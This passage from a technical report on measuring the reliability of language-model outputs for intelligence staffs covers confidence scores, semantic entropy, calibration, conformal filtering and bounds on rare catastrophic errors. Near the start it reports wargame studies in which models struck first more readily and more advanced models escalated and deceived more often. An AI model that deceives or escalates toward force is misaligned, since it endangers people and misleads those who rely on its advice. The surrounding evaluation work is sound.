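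Comparing models with people answers part of this objection. Lamparth and others ran the same US-China crisis game with human experts and with teams simulated by models. The two groups mostly chose similar strategies, but the models were more willing to strike first and to use autonomous weapons. Both groups played the same game, so its artificiality alone can't easily explain the difference. The models may still have treated the exercise as fiction when the experts did not.

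The finding about inconsistency is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the simulation being realistic. A model that gives different advice in response to identical text will probably do the same when the text describes a real crisis, unless something about how it is used in practice prevents this. The simulations are therefore fairly good evidence that advice can vary, but poor evidence of how often a model would recommend force in practice. They also involve old models, though newer ones are not necessarily safer. In simulations by Xu and others, which Doumanas and colleagues also summarize, more advanced models escalated and deceived more often.

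A staff could learn more from its own exercises. It could give the model the same messages that its officers received, in the same order, and ask for each decision 20 times in each of several equivalent wordings. If the model recommended a strike in one of 20 runs with one wording and eight of 20 with another, the staff would still not know how it would behave in a real crisis. But the staff would have good reason not to let a single answer influence a decision to strike.

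## Deciding whether to trust a single output

A 1% error rate across a system's claims doesn't help an analyst much in deciding whether to trust a single summary. That rate is an average over 20,000 claims a month, and the rate for one summary may be much higher or lower. The analyst needs a way to judge the summary that takes less work than checking all 40 of its claims by hand.

An analyst can judge the risk of a severe error partly from the type of request. In the earlier test, 0.7% of reports on routine shipping had a severe error, compared with 20% of reports on contradictory sources. To distinguish between reports of the same type, the analyst needs a confidence signal, a number computed for each output that tends to be higher when the output is right.

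Even a good confidence signal describes a group of claims rather than a single one. A claim is either true or false, so "90% confidence" can only mean that about nine in ten claims with that score turn out to be true. That group is narrower than all the system's claims, so the analyst learns more from its accuracy than from the system's overall accuracy.

### Where confidence signals come from

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which can help indicate whether to trust it. Longer sentences get lower values just because they have more tokens, so developers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The bigger problem is that the result measures the model's confidence in the wording rather than the meaning. If a model is equally likely to write "lubricant" or "lubricating oil", neither gets a high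 probability, even though both mean the same thing. Many commercial services also don't release the probabilities.

In a related method, P(True), an evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True" as the confidence score.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a numerical confidence score. This can be used with any model, but the model generates the score in the same way as the rest of its text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which these scores were more reliable than token probabilities for models trained on human ratings.

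Software can also send a model the same question several times and count how often each answer recurs. This takes more computing but needs only the text of the answers. The temperature has to be above zero, or the answers will almost always agree, even when they are wrong. Scores from the automated graders described earlier can serve as signals too.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers rarely match word for word, so a program that compares their wording will find disagreement almost everywhere. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared their meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

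1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. A language model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The full version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but simple counts worked about as well. Suppose a model answers the question "What do the drums on the *Marisol* hold?" ten times, wording the answer differently each time.

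| Meaning | Answers | $p_c$ | $-p_c \ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubricant | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Solvent | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The sources do not say | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. A program that compared only the wording would give 2.30 here, and would also give 2.30 if all ten answers to a question meant "lubricant" but were worded differently.

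For a longer text, a language model splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question several times, and the software averages the entropy of the answers over the questions. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and the method found errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

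The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on wording.

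An AUROC of 0.79 is modestly useful when errors are rare. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, the staff in the running example could flag about 2,070 of the month's 20,000 claims and catch about 89 of the 200 wrong ones. More than 95% of the flags would be false alarms.

The result may not apply to summaries. Farquhar and colleagues used models from 2023 and mostly asked trivia, science and arithmetic questions. They also withheld the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes with the passages in front of them, whereas an intelligence summarizer normally has its sources in the prompt. The software can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and reported uncertainty, although both were correct.

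### Errors that the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, so it can't detect an error that appears in all of them. If the port agent's note lists lubricant but the drums hold solvent, the model may answer "lubricant" ten times out of ten, giving an entropy of zero. The same can happen if the search retrieves a report about the *Marisol II*, since all ten answers then start from the same wrong passage. Rewording the request and repeating the search may expose that error, but generating more answers from the same passage will not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

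In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's temperature-zero answer. They tested several signals on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, using four fairly small open models.

| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
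|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary. The definition does not require the other two signals to fall, so their fall is more informative.

In a wider set of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If current commercial models follow this pattern, repeated errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, so agreement between samples will become weaker evidence that an output is correct.

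A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. When one Qwen model repeated an error, a larger Llama model repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answers and trained a small classifier on the internal states of both. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. The method requires access to the models' internals, but a staff without it can still put the question to another company's model and treat disagreement as a warning. However, if both models read the same mistaken note, they will probably still agree.

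### Checking stated confidence against results

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the claims are correct. For example, 80% of claims with a stated confidence of 80% should be correct. An evaluator can check this by having graders mark a sample of claims as correct or incorrect, sorting the claims into bins by stated confidence, and comparing the confidence in each bin with the percentage that were correct. The figures in this reliability table are invented.

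| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 85% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ claims, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

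The weighted average here is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 7 = 7$ percentage points. The result depends partly on how the evaluator chooses the bins.

A low ECE does not make a signal useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. In the table, 78% of the claims are correct, so a system that attached "78%" to every claim would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the analyst choose which claims to check.

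The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.161, and the one that always states 78% scores 0.172. Despite its overconfidence, the system in the table scores better because it tends to state higher confidence for claims that are more likely to be correct.

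The evaluator can also correct the numbers, for instance by showing analysts "88%" whenever the system states 95%. The correction holds only while the model and the mix of requests stay the same. It is also hard to check at the top of the scale, where most of a good system's claims will be. Among 20,000 claims a month, 200 would be wrong at 99% accuracy and 20 at 99.9%, but a bin of 500 claims would contain only about five errors at 99% and perhaps none at 99.9%.

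*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each model had to answer 200 private four-option questions and state the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

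The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so it is useful to compare a model's score with the score it would get by always stating the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Its score was better than the roughly 0.143 it would have got by always stating 82.7%, so its confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%, so a user would have been better off ignoring its confidence. Flash-Lite was one of the newer Google models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

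Larger models in the same family generally had better scores. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and 0.117 to 0.121 with more. But one person wrote all the questions, none requires a model to summarize documents, and the strongest models of autumn 2026 are missing. These results are a reason to test a system's confidence before showing it to analysts, but they can't replace that test.

### What a model means by "likely"

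Analysts usually express confidence in words, and Directive 203 ties each word to a range of probabilities. Models learn these words mostly from ordinary English, where they can imply different probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the median probabilities that people assigned to such words in a 2015 survey.

| Term | ODNI range | Median in the survey |
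|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 70% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% |

Respondents understood "likely" much as ODNI does, but they tended to give "unlikely" a lower probability. Their median for "unlikely" was 20%, so at least half of them put the word at or below the bottom of ODNI's range. A model that follows common usage could therefore write "unlikely" about an event with a 10% chance, which ODNI would call "very unlikely".

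*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how models convert words such as "unlikely" into numbers from 0 to 100. In preliminary tests, some models occasionally gave higher numbers to less probable events, so the researchers defined 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt. An analyst who asks a chatbot "How unlikely is this, from 0 to 100?" could easily misread the reply.

Converting a word in isolation doesn't show how a model uses it in a report, so a staff should also check the model's judgements against events. Suppose a system called 120 developments "likely" and 54 of them happened. That is 45%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 54%, which is entirely below ODNI's range for "likely". The staff could instruct the model to use the word only for more probable events and then repeat the test.

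### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A system can avoid some errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or withholding a claim when its confidence is too low. Models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

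Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Under the assumptions of their proof, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and one of them guesses at the other 30 with those odds, it will score 73 on average, while the model that answers "I don't know" will score 70.

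| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

A developer who chose between them by the usual score would pick the one that makes 24 errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

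They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A model's expected score from answering is above zero only if its chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. Otherwise it does better to abstain. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) The penalty is 1 point at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

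*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Unlike the work of Kalai and colleagues, the study doesn't state the penalty in its prompts, because it measures how often the products abstain as sold. A buyer could test a system with and without the penalty stated, to learn its default behavior and whether instructions can change it.

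Kalai and colleagues make a strong case that the usual scoring rewards guessing. But their proof and survey of ten benchmarks can't show how much of the hallucination rate comes from this scoring, or how far the rate would fall if the scoring changed. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because the scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

The remedy also depends on calibration. Suppose the system in the reliability table answers only when its confidence is above 90%. It then gives the 500 answers in the bottom row, of which 88% are right, for an average score of $0.88 - 0.12 \times 9 = -0.2$. It would have scored higher by abstaining every time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train for both goals at once. The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared difference between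 its stated confidence and the result. The operator can then set whatever threshold the task requires.

In a summary, abstaining also has a cost, because a withheld claim may be one the reader needed. If a wrong claim costs $c$ points and a missing one costs $o$, including the claim is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c - o}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 3$ and $o = 0$, this gives the 75% threshold. If a missing fact loses one point, the threshold falls to 50%. A staff might therefore include a doubtful claim about two unopened containers, and state the doubt, but leave out an equally doubtful claim about the ship's flag.

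Models sometimes refuse to answer for reasons other than low confidence. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most of the questions that models refused asked for a particular word from a well-known text, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

### Conformal prediction from the start

All these thresholds rely on the model's confidence being calibrated. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead sets its threshold from past cases, and its guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor.

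Convoy delays give a simple example of the idea. Suppose a staff has recorded the delays of 200 convoys and wants a limit that the next convoy has at least a 90% chance of meeting. If nothing sets the next convoy apart from the others, its delay is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in a ranking of all the delays. It therefore has a 181/201 chance, or 90.05%, of being among the 181 shortest, so the staff can use the 181st shortest recorded delay as the limit. The 180th would give only 89.55%.

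With $n$ past cases and an error limit of $\alpha$, the case to use is number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, which rounds up to 181. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it works even if a few convoys were days late.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used this method to remove doubtful claims from a model's output. An intelligence staff could do the same with 200 past summaries as its calibration set:

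1. Split each summary into claims and give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score was based on how often the claim recurred in five new samples.
2. Have people mark each claim as right or wrong.
3. For each summary, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, or zero if it has none. Removing every claim at or below that score would have left no errors.
4. Sort the 200 recorded scores and take the 181st smallest as the cut-off.
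5. In each new summary, remove every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

The new summary then has at least a 90% chance of containing no wrong claims. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85 and the *Marisol* summary gets these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Supported by the note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship loaded 40 drums | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| The drums hold industrial lubricant | 0.93 | Yes | Kept |
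| Loading took place on 13 May | 0.80 | No | Removed |
| The cargo is probably routine | 0.70 | No | Removed |
| The ship flies Panama's flag | 0.55 | No | Removed |

The filter removed all three unsupported claims, but it can't add anything, so the summary still omits the two unopened containers. The filter also kept the claim about lubricant, which is faithful to the note but false. The guarantee applies only to what the graders marked, so if they checked only faithfulness, it doesn't cover whether the claims are true.

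The size of the calibration set limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 200 summaries, the method can't offer an error limit below 1/201, or about 0.5%, unless it removes everything.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. It is also an average over many possible calibration sets and new reports, but a staff normally calibrates once, and its 200 summaries may happen to be unusually easy or hard. With 200 summaries, the true share of clean reports will usually be between about 86% and 94%. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 outputs at a time, the share they measured had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

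The share of error-free reports can also differ greatly between types of report, which the average doesn't show. For example, after filtering, 93% of routine reports, 87% of reports on a single event and 63% of reports on contradictory sources could be free of errors. In the earlier peacetime mix, these average to 90%. An analyst with a report on contradictory sources would be wrong to rely on the 90% figure.

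Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the standard conformal prediction method did worse on GPT-3.5's biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages few people read. They developed a version that gives a guarantee for each group the user defines. It was accurate for both well-known and little-known people, but it kept fewer claims about the little-known ones.

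A separate guarantee for each group requires enough calibration cases in that group. If only ten of the 200 summaries concern contradictory sources, and those ten are calibrated separately with a 10% error limit, the cut-off would be the score with rank $\lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$ in ascending order, which is the largest of the ten. One confident error in an old summary would then determine the cut-off for all new reports of that type.

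The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, and the shortfall can be mostly in difficult cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which hard cases become more common after calibration and the method's coverage of them drops below the guaranteed rate. With the invented rates above and the earlier wartime mix, the share of clean reports would fall from 90% to about 82%.

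Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such changes on systems that receive source documents. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered another model's output, the share of clean outputs could fall below the target. An agency that changes its model should therefore calibrate again. Chen and colleagues also replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share of clean outputs dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored that share but left many more outputs empty. An adversary who plants false reports could have a similar effect, and the agency wouldn't know in advance how many false reports to allow for.

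### The cost in withheld claims

An empty report contains no wrong claims, so a filter can meet any error limit by deleting everything. The published results show how much a filter removes in practice.

| Test | Outputs with no wrong claims after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | About 80% | About half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, search questions | About 93% | About three quarters |
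| Mohri and Hashimoto, mathematics | About 90% | About 90% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, standard score | 90% (target) | 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, improved score | 90% (target) | 39% |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions, flexible limit | 50% to 85%, depending on the question | At least 70% for most questions |

The biographies improved the most because fewer than a third of them were free of errors before filtering. In the last row, Cherian and colleagues aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and reported the probability that the result was correct, rather than fixing that probability in advance. For one question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. An analyst may find a nearly complete answer with a 63% guarantee more useful than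 one with almost everything deleted, but a commander might reasonably refuse to act on an answer with that guarantee.

These tests used older models that answered without source documents, and a language model rather than a doctor graded the medical claims. In Chen and colleagues' newer tests, which did supply sources, the filters still removed many correct claims when the error limit was strict. The choice of score mattered more than the size of the model used to compute it. A small entailment model did at least as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computing. This result may depend on the material, since the earlier comparison found that small checkers struggled with reworded news.

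The intelligence staff would start from a better position because only 1% of its claims are wrong. If errors are independent, 67% of its reports are already clean. To raise that to 90%, a filter would have to catch about 74% of the wrong claims. The automated grader in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, would fall just short, at 89%. Each month it would remove 140 wrong claims and about 990 correct ones, or roughly two correct claims per report. If one of those correct claims was the only mention of the unopened containers, removing it would create a severe omission.

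Deleting a claim can also remove support for the claims that depend on it. If a plan loses the step "Refuel at the northern depot" but keeps "Continue 400 km to the brigade", the plan could fail even if every remaining statement is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the claims it keeps are coherent as well as factual.

A staff can avoid much of this damage by marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them. The analyst would still see that the ship may have loaded on 13 May, with a warning that the claim fell below the cut-off, and could check the date in the port agent's note. The guarantee would apply only to the unmarked claims.

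## Bounding rare and severe failures

The conformal filter in the earlier example allowed an error in one report out of ten. A staff can accept that if the errors are wrong dates, but not if one of them is like the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo, which nearly led armed personnel to board a foreign vessel. Suppose the staff calls an error catastrophic if acting on it could kill people or cause other irreversible harm.

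Very rare errors of this kind can make up most of the risk. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a survey of how established reliability methods apply to AI, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) approximate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose an ordinary severe error does one unit of harm and affects 3% of reports, as in the earlier test, while a catastrophic error does 10,000 units and affects one report in 10,000. Ordinary errors then do an average of 0.03 units of harm per report, and catastrophic errors do 1 unit. A test of 200 reports has a 98% chance of containing no catastrophic error, in which case it would miss about 97% of the risk.

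### What a clean test shows

If the true rate of catastrophic errors is $p$ and reports are independent, the chance that 200 reports contain none is $(1-p)^{200}$. That is 37% at a rate of 0.5%, so a clean test is quite compatible with such a rate. At 3% it is only 0.2%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test of $n$ reports would happen just 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

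For 200 reports this gives 1.49%. There is a shortcut, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The bound is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The exact interval used earlier splits its 5% between two ends, so its upper end for a clean test would be 1.8%.)

At 500 reports a month, a rate of 1.5% means about seven catastrophic errors a month. The clean test doesn't suggest that the system makes that many, but it can't rule it out. Ruling out lower rates takes much longer:

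| Rate to rule out | Clean reports needed | Time to produce them | Grading at 11 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18 days | 55 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months | 550 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years | 5,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500 years | 550,000 hours |

A system has to be far better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of producing 30,000 reports without a failure. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A single failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the staff would need roughly 47,000 reports instead of 30,000 to make the same claim. They must not restart the count from zero after a failure, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a system will pass by chance. For example, a system with a true rate of 1.5%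 has a 5% chance of passing one test of 200 reports, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

The bound also assumes that graders recognise every catastrophic error. If they catch only 70% and find none in 200 reports, the upper bound on the error rate is 2.1% instead of 1.5%. Clustering can raise the bound more. If the 200 reports cover only a few events and carry as much information as 54 independent reports, as in the earlier example, the bound rises to 5.4%.

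### The limits of testing

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

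Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean run should mean to someone with no prior opinion of the system. If it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If we count reports instead of hours, a staff that has seen 200 clean reports can give even odds that the next 200 will also be clean. The chance that all 500 reports in a month will be clean is 200/700, or 29%.

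Fixing each fault and testing again improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose developers kept repairing it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, especially in a language model, where any change can affect the answers to every other request.

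Running several versions and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either, because the versions can fail together. If three programs each failed once in a million uses, and did so independently, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini offer one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody. The same objection applies to a staff that has three language models check one another, since all three may misread the same ambiguous manifest. Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates.

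The 1993 arithmetic applies unchanged to language models, and test inputs must still resemble those in use. But the extreme target does not carry over, because an intelligence staff might accept one catastrophic error in 10,000 or 100,000 reports, a rate much closer to what testing can verify.

The long waiting time need not apply to summaries either. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a slow system is easier to test if testers can run it faster than in real use. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing to meet their target instead of 1.1 million. Summaries can also be tested faster than in real use, because a model could write 30,000 of them within days. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli added, and grading 30,000 summaries would take 5,500 hours. The test would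 also need 30,000 realistic requests from a staff that receives 500 a month.

Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and the method of judging the answers had become more important. They also rejected the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, of a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence the organisation has the resources to collect.

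*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Vendors' updates to hosted models also limit how much evidence users can collect on one version. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a change to the model, prompt or tools may affect, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. If the vendor in the running example replaces the model every six months, the staff will never collect more than 3,000 reports on one version. Even if every report is clean, the staff can conclude from them with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

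### Conservative Bayesian inference

A staff may have reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as a good record with an earlier version. Bayesian inference combines a prior belief with test results, but the ordinary method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a much less detailed prior belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001.

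Many prior distributions fit a statement like that. The method reports the most pessimistic answer that any of them gives after the test. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states a belief about the lowest possible failure rate, which may be zero, and a degree of confidence that the rate meets an engineering goal. The second is much harder to justify.

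Suppose the staff has confidence $\theta$ that the rate of catastrophic errors is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most some higher rate $b$. The worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at $\varepsilon$, since a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the rest just above $b$, where a clean run is more likely than at any other rate that would make the claim false. After $n$ independent clean reports, the confidence in the claim is at least

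$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If the staff is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, it needs about 830 clean reports to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The rule of three requires 3,000. The bound tightens as clean reports accumulate:

| Clean reports | 95% bound without a prior | 95% bound with the 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
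| 200 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 260 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 630 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,450 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

The right-hand column is a probability that depends on the staff's belief, while the middle column shows how often the testing method would mislead. With a small test, most of the improvement comes from the belief. If the staff started with 50% confidence instead of 90%, it would need about 3,270 clean reports to claim 1 in 1,000, more than it would need without a prior. Even with the 90% starting confidence, no number of clean reports will raise its confidence in the 1 in 10,000 goal above 90%, because the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% only just above the goal, where the staff can't use clean reports to tell the two rates apart.

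Critics therefore ask where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini show that success with earlier systems gives little support for such a figure. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all of $n$ attempts, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each of those eight systems would have to have been shown to meet the goal, which by testing alone takes 30,000 clean reports. The new system would also have to resemble the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

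The word "conservative" can also mislead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the statistical model, the claim and the beliefs someone can justify. For example, a prior that is pessimistic after a run with no failures may not be pessimistic after a failure.

Some practitioners reject numerical claims about design faults altogether. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that people they respected saw such claims as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The two researchers replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a probability, and that a calculation is useful if it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak. Their reply justifies writing down a prior, but it doesn't make a prior of 90% more credible. A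 staff that uses a prior should also publish the bound calculated without it.

### Testing the dangerous requests more often

An evaluator can also put more of the test where catastrophic errors seem likely. Suppose a search of the logs shows that one request in 1,000 concerns two ships with nearly the same name and contradictory reports about their cargo. The staff would receive one such request every two months. The evaluator writes 300 of them, and graders find a catastrophic error in six of the resulting reports, or 2%. Weighted back to the operational profile, these requests contribute

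$$0.001 \times 0.02 = 0.00002$$

to the overall rate, or one catastrophic error in 50,000 reports. A random test would need about 50,000 reports just to find one such error on average.

The calculation covers only one source of catastrophic errors. For the other 99.9% of requests, the staff has only its 200 clean reports, which are consistent with a catastrophic error rate as high as 1.5%. The overall bound will fall only if the staff can show that catastrophic errors are very rare outside the conditions it has stress-tested. The result also depends on the estimated share of requests made under those conditions. If that share is 1% in wartime instead of 0.1%, those requests will contribute ten times as many errors.

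Hardware engineers have an advantage here because they often know how a stress such as heat shortens a component's life. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that software usually has no such identifiable stress factor, and that stress tests were better for finding faults than for estimating reliability. Pan and colleagues do recommend accelerated testing for AI, to learn how performance degrades and to check that the organisation can detect, contain and recover from failures. Such testing can mean running more tasks, feeding in corrupted or hostile material, or making tools fail.

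### Making rare outputs common

A model can also fail rarely on a single request. It might wrongly report uranium in one of every 10,000 summaries of the same manifest, and 500 runs would have only a 5% chance of producing that error. Importance sampling uses a modified model that fails much more often, then weights its outputs to correct for the change. If the modified model writes "uranium" half the time, each such output gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 runs will contain the error, and $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$ gives the original rate of 0.0001.

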